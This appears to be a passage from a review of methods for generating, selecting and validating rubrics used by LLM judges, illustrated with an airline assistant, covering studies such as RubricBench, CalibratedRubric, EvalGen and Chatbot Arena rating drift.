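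Rubrics are much harder to judge from their text alone than from example answers. In another test, the researchers added a plausible but harmful criterion to rubrics from HealthBench, a medical benchmark. DeepSeek-V4-Flash identified the better rubric 40% of the time from the text and 91% of the time from answers written to fit each version.

This method uses the comparator's judgement in place of human intent. Yang and colleagues warn that the comparator may misjudge answers it can't verify, such as complex code. Its criteria may also differ from the airline's. If it favours quick service, it could choose the conversation in which the assistant books at once, and the system would then reject the price criterion. The airline should have its staff compare at least some of the pairs.

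### Item response theory

When a pipeline produces hundreds of criteria, checking all of them on every answer becomes expensive. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, choose a smaller set with item response theory, which comes from educational testing. An exam question that every student gets right tells the examiner nothing about who is stronger, and neither does one that everybody gets wrong. The theory describes each question by its difficulty and by its discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. Here the criteria are the questions and the AI systems are the students:

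P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

information = a² × P × (1 − P)

P is the chance that a system with ability θ meets the criterion, b is the criterion's difficulty, and a is its discrimination. When ability equals difficulty, P is 0.5. With a = 1, a criterion that a system meets half the time provides 0.25 units of information about the system's ability. A criterion that it meets 99% of the time provides about 0.01, or one twenty-fifth as much.

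Before selecting criteria, CalibratedRubric discards those that judges can't apply consistently. It scores each criterion by adding one to the number of outputs on which all judges agree, then dividing by the total number of outputs plus two. The strictest setting requires a score of at least 0.80, so with ten outputs, a criterion passes if all judges agree on nine (10/12, or 0.83) but not if they agree on only eight (9/12, or 0.75).

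An older rule kept a criterion only if all judges agreed on every output, so it discards more good criteria as the number of outputs grows. Three judges who each make independent errors 4.5% of the time agree on any one output about 87% of the time, but they agree on all ten of ten outputs only about 25% of the time.

On JudgmentBench, a set of legal tasks with human labels, the consistency filter raised agreement between the judges and people from a kappa of 0.604 to 0.743. Part of that gain comes from dropping the criteria that are hardest to judge. Consistent judges can also make the same mistakes, and here they gave positive verdicts 56% to 63% of the time, compared with 47% for people.

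CalibratedRubric then builds the set one criterion at a time, favouring criteria that are informative at levels of ability the set doesn't yet cover well. On one group of financial tasks, 49 criteria chosen this way ranked the systems about as well as 131 chosen at random. The reference ranking came from other criteria in the same collection, so the result shows that the method can grade with fewer criteria, but not that it brings the grades closer to what people want.

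### What selection can delete

The information formula suits someone who wants to rank systems. The airline also wants to catch serious failures, and the formula can remove the criteria that matter most for that. Suppose the airline tests five versions of its assistant on 20 conversations each, and every version cancels the wrong person's ticket in 1% of conversations. There is about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none of the 100 conversations contains this failure. In that case, every version would pass the criterion every time, and CalibratedRubric would assign it zero information and drop it. It would also drop a criterion about baggage fees if every version omitted them, although a failure shared by all versions is probably the first one to fix.

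Criteria that survive can still get too little weight, because CalibratedRubric sets weights in proportion to information. RUBICON's measure of separation has a similar bias. If the wrong cancellation occurs in two of the 60 bad conversations and none of the good ones, and the judge gives 10 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the bad conversations average 9.67 and the good ones 10. The criterion adds a third of a point of separation, so it would rank below "The assistant is polite", which added half a point in the earlier example.

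In one of Chen and colleagues' comparisons, with six systems, a strict filter kept none of the criteria for high-risk tasks. For safety, they suggest minimising the expected loss from undetected violations instead, but they haven't tested this because their benchmarks don't assign a loss to each violation. An airline could estimate these losses. If a wrong cancellation costs $2,000 and occurs in 1% of conversations, missing all of them costs $20,000 per thousand conversations. Missing every long-winded reply costs $300 per thousand conversations if each one costs $1 in lost goodwill and they occur in 30% of conversations.

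When a criterion gives every attempt the same verdict, Hasanbeig and colleagues treat that as a reason to examine it, but not as enough reason to delete it, because every attempt may legitimately satisfy a safety requirement. A constant criterion differs in this respect from RIFT's former "low signal" defect. Giving all the assistants the same mark is correct if they all cancelled the right tickets, but if one cancelled the wrong ticket and still passed, the criterion or the judge needs repair.

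The airline can therefore keep a short list of serious failures whose criteria no selection procedure may remove, and test those criteria on edited transcripts, much as Yang and colleagues write answers that violate a criterion. Its staff could take ten good conversations, edit each so that the cancelled booking belongs to another passenger, and check whether the judge fails all ten. That result would be some evidence that the judge catches this failure, but a judge that misses a quarter of such cases would still fail all ten about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.06). With 60 edited conversations, a perfect result would make a miss rate above about 5% unlikely.

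## Testing machine-written rubrics against human judgement

Editing conversations shows whether a judge catches one failure. To test a whole model-written rubric, the airline can compare its criteria with a list that staff wrote independently. It can also have the judge apply the rubric to graded conversations and compare the verdicts with the grades. Finally, it can change a criterion or a conversation so that the correct verdict changes, and check whether the judge's verdict changes too.

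Comparing lists tests the rubric's validity, meaning how well its criteria capture what people care about. Changing a criterion tests the judge's compliance, meaning whether its verdicts follow from the criteria as written. A judge can apply a useless criterion perfectly or fail to apply a valid one. Agreement with the staff's grades comes closest to what the airline wants to know, but it depends on both validity and compliance.

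### The RubricBench experiment

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy judges lose when they write their own rubrics. They took 1,147 pairs of answers from existing datasets in which people had already marked the better answer. The requests cover chat, coding, science, instruction following and safety. They kept only difficult pairs, such as those in which the worse answer is at least one and a half times as long as the better one or sounds more confident.

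Expert annotators drafted the human rubrics from the request alone, without seeing either answer. Two annotators worked independently on each request, and a senior reviewer merged their drafts, keeping only the criteria on which both annotators agreed. Most finished rubrics have four to six yes-or-no criteria.

Each judge then picked the better answer in three conditions: with no rubric, with a rubric a model had written from the request, and with the human rubric. The table gives the percentage of correct choices. Guessing would score 50%.

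| Judge | No rubric | Model-written rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |

The main result is a gap of about 27 points between model-written and human rubrics. The gap ranges from 22 to 28 points and is nearly as large for strong judges as for weak ones. Without a rubric, two judges did worse than guessing, probably because the researchers chose pairs in which the worse answer looks better. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs, where the better answer more often looks better.

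Because each judge used rubrics from its own model, the table doesn't fully separate bad criteria from bad judging. A smaller test on 100 random pairs separated them by having both people and Gemini apply both kinds of rubric. People chose correctly 92% of the time with the human rubrics and 61% with rubrics written by Gemini. Gemini scored 83% with the human rubrics and 54% with its own. Switching from human to Gemini-written rubrics therefore lowered accuracy by 29 to 31 points, while replacing people with Gemini as the judge lowered it by only 7 to 9.

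Generating more rubrics didn't help. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32. Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4% with only two criteria drawn at random from the human rubric, compared with 58.0% with a complete rubric of its own.

In one case, a user asked for Java code to convert SQL queries to MongoDB's format and wanted it "to handle all the cases". That isn't realistic, so the human rubric required the answer to say so and to state which queries it supports. The model's rubric instead required a specific library and design pattern that the user hadn't requested, which RIFT would class as misaligned criteria. A partial converter that was presented as handling everything passed the model's rubric, although people had rejected it. The answer people preferred, which acknowledged the limits and offered a narrower solution, failed for being incomplete.

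The models seem to write criteria that reward doing whatever the user asked. This is most harmful when the right response is to refuse. On the safety pairs, Gemini 3 Flash was right 25.3% of the time with model-written criteria and 91.3% with human-written ones.

### What an unmatched criterion means

Zhang and colleagues also compared the two kinds of rubric directly, using two measures:

rubric recall = human criteria matched by at least one machine criterion / all human criteria

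hallucination rate = machine criteria that match no human criterion / all machine criteria

Suppose the airline's staff write 5 criteria and a model writes 12. If 3 of the staff's criteria match any of the model's, recall is 60%. If 8 of the model's criteria match none of the staff's, the hallucination rate is 67%. Across five published methods for generating rubrics, recall ranged from 26% to 54% and the hallucination rate from 54% to 76%. CheckEval, which had the highest recall, starts from general criteria that people have chosen.

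"Hallucination" is a misleading name, because an unmatched criterion may be a valid one that the annotators missed. The senior reviewer could also drop a criterion that only one annotator had proposed, and if a model proposed the same criterion, it would be counted as a hallucination.

The matching rule is also strict. Two criteria match only if they would accept and reject essentially the same answers. For example, the airline's price criterion requires the assistant to state the full price and get the customer's agreement. If a model wrote these two requirements as separate criteria, neither would match, so the model would be counted as missing one criterion and hallucinating two.

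Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how necessary each criterion was for the user's request. It put 17.9% of a sample of machine criteria and 10.1% of the human criteria in the lowest category, which is for irrelevant or invented requirements. A model's ratings are weak evidence, but they suggest that many unmatched criteria are relevant.

The matching is only moderately reliable. A language model matched the criteria, and it agreed with people on 79% of a sample of 200. If the model and the people each judged 70% of the criteria to be unmatched, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be 0.50.

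A rubric that overlaps little with a human-written one can still give good verdicts. AdaMAST's categories differed from the engineers' hand-made list, yet models that used AdaMAST's categories agreed better with the engineers' labels. The airline should therefore have its staff read the unmatched criteria and decide which ones they want. The answer will depend on whom the airline asks, since experts and ordinary customers can want different things.

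### Finding criteria and choosing among them

Recall improves when a model can write a very long list. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, generated criteria for reviewing the documents behind company mergers and similar deals. Their system searches the documents in several ways, such as going through contracts clause by clause or tracing one company's name through every file. On four tasks held out during development, its full list covered 87.6% of the criteria experts had written.

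That list was too long to use, so the system ranked the criteria without using the experts' rubric. The top 60 covered only 34.9% of the experts' criteria. A different 60 from the same list, chosen using the experts' rubric, covered the full 87.6%. The model had therefore generated most of the right criteria, but the system could not reliably identify them without the experts' rubric.

The ranking method caused part of the problem because it favoured criteria that closely resembled others on the list. Variations on one point can quickly fill the sixty places, while an important criterion that appears only once ranks low. The coverage figures also depend on matches made by the same model that wrote the criteria, and Karkehabadi and colleagues did not have people check those matches.

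### From prompts to behaviour

The machine rubrics in RubricBench are written from the request alone, whereas the airline's pipeline reads conversations. A model that compared the two SQL answers could notice that only one admits its limits, and could learn from human grades which was better. But if every answer in the batch claimed to handle all cases, the model would learn nothing from comparing them. The 27-point gap therefore doesn't predict how far a rubric drawn from behaviour will fall short. The airline can still reuse the experiment's design by having the same judge grade the same conversations with the manager's criteria, with the model's criteria and with no rubric, choosing conversations that weren't used to write either list.

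*Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) provides some evidence about adding examples of behaviour. In its framework, GER-Eval, five models write criteria for four kinds of text: dialogue, replies to instructions, news summaries and biomedical summaries. Depending on the condition, the models see only a description of the task, the description with sample inputs, or the inputs with one good and one bad output, chosen by human ratings. The last condition is a small version of learning from graded conversations.

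On average, 78% of the criteria written from the description alone matched a human criterion, compared with 77% when the models also saw good and bad outputs. But the effect varied widely by model, with Llama's share rising from 73% to 94% and GPT-4o's falling from 86% to 68%. One pair of outputs gives a model much less to learn from than the airline's 60 bad conversations, but these results show that graded examples don't guarantee criteria closer to people's own.

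These overlaps are much higher than RubricBench's. Working from the description alone, models averaged 91% for dialogue, 87% for replies to instructions, 73% for biomedical summaries and 61% for news summaries. The human criteria are broad qualities such as coherence and relevance, which apply to every output in a dataset and are easier to guess than the requirements of one request. The airline also needs criteria that apply to a whole batch, so GER-Eval is the closer comparison in this respect. However, the measure doesn't count human criteria that the model left out, so a model that listed two good criteria and omitted four others would score 100%.

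Different judges can also interpret broad criteria differently. When several models applied Llama's criteria to dialogue, their intraclass correlation, a measure of consistency where 1 is perfect, was 0.73 to 0.81. For biomedical summaries it was below 0.2, even on criteria with familiar names such as accuracy and relevance.

### Similar criteria, different scores

If two rubrics contain similar criteria, they should give similar scores. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) tested this with rubrics that Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, wrote for 300 medical questions from HealthBench. In one condition the model saw only the question, and in another it also saw physicians' rubrics for 20 similar questions. A second model rated how similar Qwen's criteria were to the physicians' criteria for the same question, and a judge scored physician-written answers with each rubric.

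| Rubric writer | Similarity to physicians' criteria | Correlation with physicians' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| With physicians' rubrics for similar questions | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 0.55 | 0.33 |

The last column compares the order in which the two rubrics ranked the answers. Showing the model related rubrics improved both figures. Training it with rewards that included similarity to the physicians' criteria made its criteria more similar to theirs but the resulting scores less similar. A team that selects its rubric generator by overlap alone could therefore choose one whose rubrics grade worse.

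The share of unmatched criteria also depended heavily on the similarity threshold for a match. For rubrics written from the question alone, 9% of criteria were unmatched at a threshold of 0.1 and 56% at a threshold of 0.2. Such figures are comparable only between studies that use the same matching rule.

The average scores show a larger problem. The physicians' answers averaged 0.37 under the physicians' rubrics, but −0.04 under the rubrics written from the question alone. One of the published examples suggests a reason. For a question from a woman in labour at a small rural health post, the model wrote ten criteria. One was "Avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care", worth −5 points, so a correct answer loses five points for meeting it. Five of the ten criteria deduct points for doing the right thing in this way. The positive points add up to 17 and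 the negative ones to −17, so an answer that did everything right would score zero. Comparing the criteria's wording would not reveal the error, because the points aren't part of the wording.

Dhole and Agichtein also found that human-written criteria for a single question distinguished good answers from bad ones more accurately than criteria shared by many questions, because a good answer and a bad one often both met the shared criteria. This is a reason for caution about batch-wide lists. The shared criteria were still better than no rubric, at least at spotting bad answers that a model had written to fit rubrics for unrelated questions.

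### Whether the judge follows the criterion

These score comparisons all assume that the judge follows the rubric. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*. They took 1,000 HealthBench conversations with answers from two small models, Gemma and Llama, and had another model, Mistral-7B, rewrite the criteria to mean the opposite. The judge then graded each answer against both the original criterion and the reversed one. Its verdict flipped, as it should have, in only 16.8% of cases for Gemma's answers and 32.2% for Llama's.

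Most of the remaining verdicts were "violated" both times (82.4% for Gemma and 64.7% for Llama). Some of these may be correct, because a response can fail both a criterion and its opposite. For example, a response that never mentions refunds fails both "tells the customer that the fare is refundable" and "tells the customer that the fare is not refundable". The researchers checked by hand that the meaning was reversed, but a verdict has to flip only if the new criterion is an exact negation of the old one. The test therefore probably exaggerates how often the judge ignored the criterion.

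A second test avoids this difficulty by changing the answer instead. For each of 493 criteria, Mistral-7B wrote one answer meant to satisfy the criterion and another meant to violate it. The judge gave the right verdict on both answers in 37.7% of pairs and the wrong verdict on both in 17.8%. Tossing a coin for each answer would give 25% for each outcome, so the judge did only somewhat better than chance. Some answers may not have satisfied or violated the criterion as they were meant to, although the researchers inspected these too.

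The judge in both tests was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, and Bagaria and colleagues did not test a stronger one. Other work suggests that a stronger judge would do much better. In *RubricEval*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models decide whether an answer met a single criterion. On the easier of their 3,486 cases, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a balanced accuracy of 65%, while two much larger open models reached about 90%. On the harder cases, GPT-4o scored only 56%, Gemini 3 Pro 83% and OpenAI's o3 85%, although o3 was also used in producing the reference labels.

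A judge's score also depends on how it is asked to apply the criteria. On a sample of these cases, GPT-4.1 scored 63% when it checked all the criteria at once and gave only verdicts, and 82% when it checked one criterion per call and explained its reasoning first.

Newer judges can still be sensitive to how a rubric numbers its scale. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, kept the descriptions of quality but reversed the numbers, so that 1 meant excellent instead of 5. They then converted the scores back and compared them with the judges' original scores. In 30 of 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, agreement fell by more than two percentage points beyond the variation between repeated runs. For GPT-5.4, the drop was at most about 4 points on four benchmarks, but 16 on the fifth, which uses a ten-point scale. Yes-or-no criteria avoid this particular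 problem. The experiment changes only the numbers, though, so it doesn't show how often a current judge would respond correctly to a reversed criterion.

The airline can test whether its own judge is consistent by writing a criterion and its exact negation. One version of the price criterion would pass a booking if the customer had agreed to the full price, and the other would pass it if the customer had not. Every booking should pass one version and fail the other. A perfect result wouldn't prove the verdicts right, since a judge with an outdated fee table could be wrong on both versions.

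### Why good rubrics can give bad scores, and bad rubrics good ones

A valid rubric gives inaccurate scores when the judge doesn't treat its criteria as binding. In one RubricBench case, the human rubric required complete replacement code. The judge noted that one answer lacked this code but still chose that answer for its better explanation. In another, both answers failed an essential requirement, and the judge chose between them by counting the other criteria each one met.

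The judge may also lack the knowledge to apply a criterion. In GER-Eval, when models used the datasets' own human criteria, their scores correlated with human scores at 0.77 to 0.82 for dialogue, but at only −0.09 to 0.30 for biomedical summaries. Consistent scores were not necessarily accurate. Mixtral's biomedical scores with and without worked examples correlated at 0.76 with each other, but at only about 0.3 with the human scores.

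A judge that faithfully follows an invalid rubric can still give bad scores. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) had judges grade security reports on invented computer systems, using checks written either by a researcher or by a model. A report had to pass every check. With the researcher's checks, three current Claude models passed 96% to 100% of the correct reports. With the model's checks, the same judges passed 0% to 4%, mostly because the checks required extra material, such as advice on fixing the problem. The comparison favours the researcher's checks, since the researcher knew which flaws the reports contained, but it shows that a few unnecessary requirements can cause judges to reject nearly every correct report.

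A rubric that fails almost everything can look accurate if most of the test examples are flawed. One generated rubric passed only 5.6% of correct reports but caught 98.6% of flawed ones. On a test set where 90% of the reports are flawed, its accuracy would be 89%. A rubric with the same rates would be only 34% accurate on the airline's conversations, 30% of which are bad. It would score almost 100% on a test made up only of conversations that staff had edited to contain a failure. The airline should therefore include good conversations in every test, and separately report the share of good ones passed and the share of bad ones caught.

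An irrelevant criterion, such as the airline's penalty for long conversations, can also score well. A judge that failed every long conversation and passed every short one would agree with the staff on 136 of the 200, which gives a kappa of about 0.24.

A judge can make up for a bad rubric by not following it too closely. Asgari and colleagues tried ten general criteria for whether an answer stays faithful to its sources. When an answer had to meet every criterion on a checklist, the judge passed 41% of the answers that human annotators had judged faithful. When the judge read the same criteria as one paragraph and gave a single verdict, it passed 75%, because one doubtful inference no longer failed the whole answer. If the airline switches to a more literal judge and agreement with its staff falls, the cause may be a fault that was already in the rubric.

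## How people's own criteria differ and change

Testing a rubric against the airline reviewers' grades assumes that the reviewers would give the same grades again. If they regraded their 200 conversations next month, some grades would change, and a different group of reviewers would disagree with both sets. Before the airline blames a mismatch on the rubric or the judge, it needs to know how much of the mismatch comes from reviewers changing their minds or disagreeing with each other.

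### Criteria drift in EvalGen

The term "criteria drift" comes from work on EvalGen, a tool that Shreya Shankar and colleagues presented in 2024. EvalGen helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's outputs. GPT-4 suggests criteria based on the developer's prompt, and the developer can edit or delete them and add others. GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks for each criterion, either as code or as instructions for a model acting as judge. Meanwhile, the developer marks outputs with a thumbs up or down, and for each criterion EvalGen keeps the check that agrees best with those marks.

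Nine practitioners who had built products with language models tried the tool for up to 40 minutes each. In the test task, a model had to name up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, in each of 100 tweets, without extracting hashtags. The researchers noticed that people needed criteria to grade the outputs, but also needed to grade outputs to work out their criteria. One participant regretted choosing criteria first, and said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before starting.

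Five of the nine participants changed their criteria as they graded. They wanted new criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing ones. Two participants began by rejecting any output that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to accept those in which most of the entities were proper nouns. One of the two also gave some bad grades just to stay consistent with earlier ones.

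Participants could also mean different things by the same criterion. Everyone wanted to keep hashtags out of the results. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant wanted the model to leave Nike out, while another wanted "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both a check that looked for the # character, which matched only the second person's grades.

Shankar and colleagues suspect that criteria never fully settle, because people adapt them to the outputs they see and new outputs keep arriving. A single short session can't show this. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) follows a chatbot project for 12 weeks and reports much less change. Teaching experts helped write the criteria and made no major structural changes to them after trying the chatbot. This may be because they had presumably seen many good and bad explanations before, whereas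 few people have settled views on whether a list of entities should include hashtags.

### What human input added

Shankar and colleagues also compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier system that writes criteria and selects checks without consulting anyone. They ran both on a model's summaries of 84 doctor-patient conversations and its descriptions of 100 products. Two of the researchers graded every output and marked 27 summaries and 49 product descriptions as bad.

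They scored each set of checks on two rates. Coverage here means the share of bad outputs that fail at least one check, which is different from AutoLibra's measure of the same name. The false failure rate is the share of good outputs that fail at least one check. Alignment is the harmonic mean of coverage and one minus the false failure rate:

alignment = 2 × coverage × (1 − false failure rate) / (coverage + 1 − false failure rate)

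For EvalGen's checks on the product descriptions, this gives 2 × 0.73 × 0.61 / (0.73 + 0.61) ≈ 0.66. The harmonic mean is low unless both parts are high. A set of checks that never failed anything would have a coverage of 0 and a false failure rate of 0. The ordinary average of its coverage and 1 minus its false failure rate would be 0.5, but its alignment is 0.

| | Medical: EvalGen | Medical: SPADE | Products: EvalGen | Products: SPADE |
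|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of checks | 3 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Coverage | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| False failure rate | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Alignment | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.54 |

On the product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks caught about 36 of the 49 bad outputs, while SPADE's nine caught about 24. Both sets wrongly rejected about 20 of the 51 good ones. One of SPADE's checks searched for phrases such as "never order" and "disappointed", whereas EvalGen had a language model judge whether the description was positive throughout. On the medical summaries, human input reduced the number of checks from five to three, but EvalGen caught no more bad outputs than SPADE, and both missed two-thirds of them.

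The researchers both wrote EvalGen's criteria and supplied the grades, which probably helped EvalGen. But SPADE had all the grades, while EvalGen had only 16 per task. Two tasks are too few to show how often human input would raise coverage.

### Experts, lay users and models

The airline also has to decide whose criteria to use. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024) compared criteria from ten experts (five dietitians and five mathematics teachers), ten lay users who had received help from such experts, and five language models. Everyone first saw three questions in one of the two fields, without answers, and wrote criteria for judging answers to them. They then read three model-written answers to each question and revised their criteria or added new ones.

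The first sets of criteria already differed. One dietitian required any recommended cereal to have less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar, and at least 10% for fibre and for protein. Lay users cared more about plain language, layout and a full list of ingredients. The models mostly restated the requirements in the question. At the airline, a fares specialist might check that the assistant has applied the right tax, while a customer wants to see the total at a glance. A rubric based on only one person's criteria would leave out something the other needs.

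Reading the answers changed the criteria people wrote. The dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand until they saw some answers, and then they wrote an average of 4.2. The average number about asking the user follow-up questions fell from 2.6 to 0.6. The second count includes only new and revised criteria, so the drop doesn't mean the dietitians had stopped caring about follow-up questions.

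Some of the new criteria corrected mistakes in the answers. After an answer recommended diets she considered unsuitable, one dietitian added that answers should not include the paleo diet or carb cycling. Other criteria copied something the answers already did. After one answer opened by saying that a cereal was a poor choice, a dietitian required the verdict to come first. Experts, lay users and models all converged on features like this. The models relied on the answers most. One model added a criterion about the cereal's sugar content only after an answer had mentioned it, though an expert had included it from the start. Unlike the people, the models didn't add criteria about missing or incorrect information.

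Szymanski and colleagues ask whether these changes are genuine criteria drift or closer to overfitting, where a standard fits the examples at hand too closely to be useful elsewhere. Their experiment can't settle this because everyone in a field read the same answers. People may have converged on putting the verdict first because it helps readers, or because they had all just seen it done. The experiment also had no group that spent the second stage thinking about the question without seeing any answers, so some of the new criteria may have come just from the extra time.

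They recommend that experts write criteria before seeing any outputs, then return later to look for errors. They recommend that models draft criteria from the task alone. They have not tested this workflow, or whether any group's criteria lead to more accurate scores. The models in their study had no grades or comments showing which features were faults, so the advice applies less directly to a pipeline that reads the airline's 60 bad conversations.

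### The same idea, three weeks later

Researchers can test whether people's standards change over time by asking them to rate the same thing twice. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers at Duke University rate seven research ideas on two occasions, with a median gap of 23 days. Each time, a language model had written six of the ideas. The seventh was a control that summarised a published paper in the participant's field. It was the same on both occasions, but participants didn't know it would be repeated. They scored every idea on eight qualities, such as originality and clarity, and gave it an overall mark from 0 to 10.

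The overall marks for the control had a test-retest reliability of 0.59, where 1 would mean that everyone gave the same mark twice. Zhang and colleagues calculate that one person's mark would have to move by more than 4.4 points to show with confidence that the person's opinion had changed. Most changes of mind on a ten-point scale are smaller than that, so a single regrade is weak evidence of whether an individual has changed their mind.

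The average mark for the control rose by 0.44 points, but the rise was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01). It became significant only under some methods of removing outliers. The study therefore gives good evidence that ratings are noisy but only weak evidence that standards moved in one direction, which is less than its title suggests.

The researchers' priorities seem to have been steadier. Zhang and colleagues estimated how much each of the eight qualities contributed to the overall mark, and found no significant change in any of these weights. However, a study of this size could easily miss small changes.

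The control also changed the verdict on an attempt to improve the ideas. After the first round, Zhang and colleagues tuned an automatic evaluator to the ratings and had it choose six ideas for each participant from the same pool of 100 as before. The new selection scored 0.29 points higher than the first, which would normally count as a success. But the control had risen by 0.44 points without any improvement at all:

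corrected gain = change in AI ideas − change in control = 0.29 − 0.44 = −0.15

The gain vanished after the correction, but the confidence interval for the corrected figure runs from −0.77 to 0.45, so a true gain of 0.29 is still possible. Each participant had only one control idea, and subtracting one noisy rating from another adds noise. In a separate check, 24 other researchers rated the same seven ideas twice. Their marks rose by only 0.13 points on average, which was not significant either. Using that figure for the correction would leave a gain of 0.16. The method is sound, but the airline should repeat dozens of conversations instead of one.

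### A rising pass mark

A much larger dataset makes it easier to separate a change in standards from noise. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors ask two anonymous models a question, then choose the better answer, declare a tie or say both are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed about 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions had not changed.

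For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from a base where such votes averaged 17.1%. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had many votes both early and late in the period, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Yet in 2024, when visitors cast most of the votes, those who picked a winner chose the stronger model as often at the end as at the beginning. Visitors had raised their standard for an acceptable answer without changing their minds about which model was better.

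New and fussier visitors don't explain the whole rise, because it also appeared among repeated votes from the same network address. Harder questions are a more serious explanation. The trend barely changed when Chen and colleagues adjusted for the questions' language, subject and difficulty, but the voting records don't include the questions. For questions that recurred often, the estimated rise was similar, at 1.61 points a month, but not statistically significant.

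If the airline's staff become stricter in the same way, an assistant that hasn't changed will appear to get worse. Asking reviewers which of two conversations is better would be less affected by this than asking whether each one is good. If the airline still needs good-or-bad grades to set a pass mark, it can have staff regrade some old conversations alongside the new ones. Chen and colleagues removed most of the trend for individual models by subtracting the change in votes on other unchanged models.

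### Steering criteria with Attune

If people discover their criteria by looking at outputs, a tool could show them criteria taken from the data and let them make corrections. *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) presents Attune, which does this for batches of records such as essays or patient notes. A language model compares many pairs of records and, for each pair, picks a winner or a tie and gives reasons. Attune merges the reasons into a list of criteria. An optimisation program then finds the scores that contradict the fewest comparisons, and Attune writes rules describing what the records at each score have in common.

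The user can add or delete criteria, edit the rules or drag a record to a different score. The program treats any score the user sets as fixed and recalculates the others. On 86 simulated casualties, Attune's scores matched the benchmark's labels in 60% of cases without any feedback, 63% with one correct example for each score, and 86% when the researchers turned the benchmark's written guidelines into rules. A method that rewrites the scoring prompt automatically reached 36%, 46% and 78% with the same information. The large gain from the guidelines suggests that comparing records had missed much of what the experts wanted.

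Eight people with expertise in medicine, law, education or AI evaluation then tried Attune. Most added or deleted a few criteria near the start, but they rarely returned to the list and spent most of their time adjusting scores and rules. They may have had less to discover than EvalGen's users because their list already reflected the data, or they may have accepted the list because it looked plausible. Chopra and colleagues had no comparison group that could distinguish between these explanations.

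One of their observations gives some reason to worry that people may defer too readily to Attune. When participants added a criterion that turned out to be false for every record, they took this as reassurance that Attune's list was complete. But a criterion about disclosing baggage fees would also be false for every conversation if the airline's assistant never disclosed them.

The participants also wanted to combine criteria in different ways, so two people can agree on every criterion and still disagree about the final score. An emergency surgeon asked for nested conditions, because the same symptom matters more in some patients than in others, while a teaching assistant preferred to add and subtract points.

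### Learning, inconsistency or influence

Suppose an employee of the airline reads 50 conversations and then decides that the assistant must mention baggage fees. The airline could conclude that the employee has learned something and update the rubric. In support of this, EvalGen's users and the dietitians both added sensible criteria after seeing real mistakes.

The two EvalGen users who relaxed their rule about proper nouns are harder to judge. They may have realised that the rule was too strict for the purpose, or they may have got used to what the model produced. If the airline's staff read hundreds of conversations that didn't mention a baggage fee, they might stop expecting one, and if the rubric were changed to match, the assistant's most common mistake would pass.

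Regrading old conversations can separate some of these possibilities. The airline could give a reviewer 40 conversations from last month, chosen at random, without showing the earlier grades. Different causes should leave different patterns:

| Cause | Expected changes in the grades |
|---|---|
| The reviewer has learned that baggage fees matter | Conversations with an undisclosed fee go from good to bad, and the rest stay the same |
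| The reviewer has become stricter in general | Conversations of many kinds go from good to bad, and few go the other way |
| The reviewer is inconsistent | Similar numbers change in each direction, with no common feature |

If eight grades changed and all eight went from good to bad, inconsistency alone would be an unlikely explanation, because eight random changes would all go in the same direction less than 1% of the time. If four changed each way, the airline would have no evidence that the reviewer's standard had changed, and no reason to edit the rubric.

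Regrading can't show whether reviewers learned something or were influenced by the outputs, since either can produce a consistent change. To find out, the airline would have to vary what reviewers see. It could randomly divide them into two groups, one reading conversations in which the assistant offers a hotel with every flight and the other reading conversations without such offers. Both groups would then grade the same new conversations. If only the first group marked conversations down for lacking a hotel offer, exposure would have shaped the criterion. The airline could also check criteria against complaints and refund requests. If undisclosed fees bother customers, a criterion about those fees should help predict both.

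Of these studies, only the one on Chatbot Arena tested the effect of randomly chosen outputs. Because the website chooses which models a visitor sees, Chen and colleagues could test whether seeing strong models in one vote made that visitor harsher in the next, and they found that it did not. This counts against an immediate contrast effect, but people could still adapt slowly over months of using better models.

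Until someone runs such an experiment on rubrics, the airline has to judge each change by the reason behind it. If customers were charged a fee they hadn't agreed to, the airline has good reason to add a criterion and regrade the earlier conversations with it. It shouldn't relax a criterion just because the assistant usually fails it, since that reasoning would excuse any common failure. Stricter grading overall may also be justified if customers have come to expect more. The airline should then raise the standard openly and record the date, so that nobody later mistakes the lower scores for a decline in the assistant.

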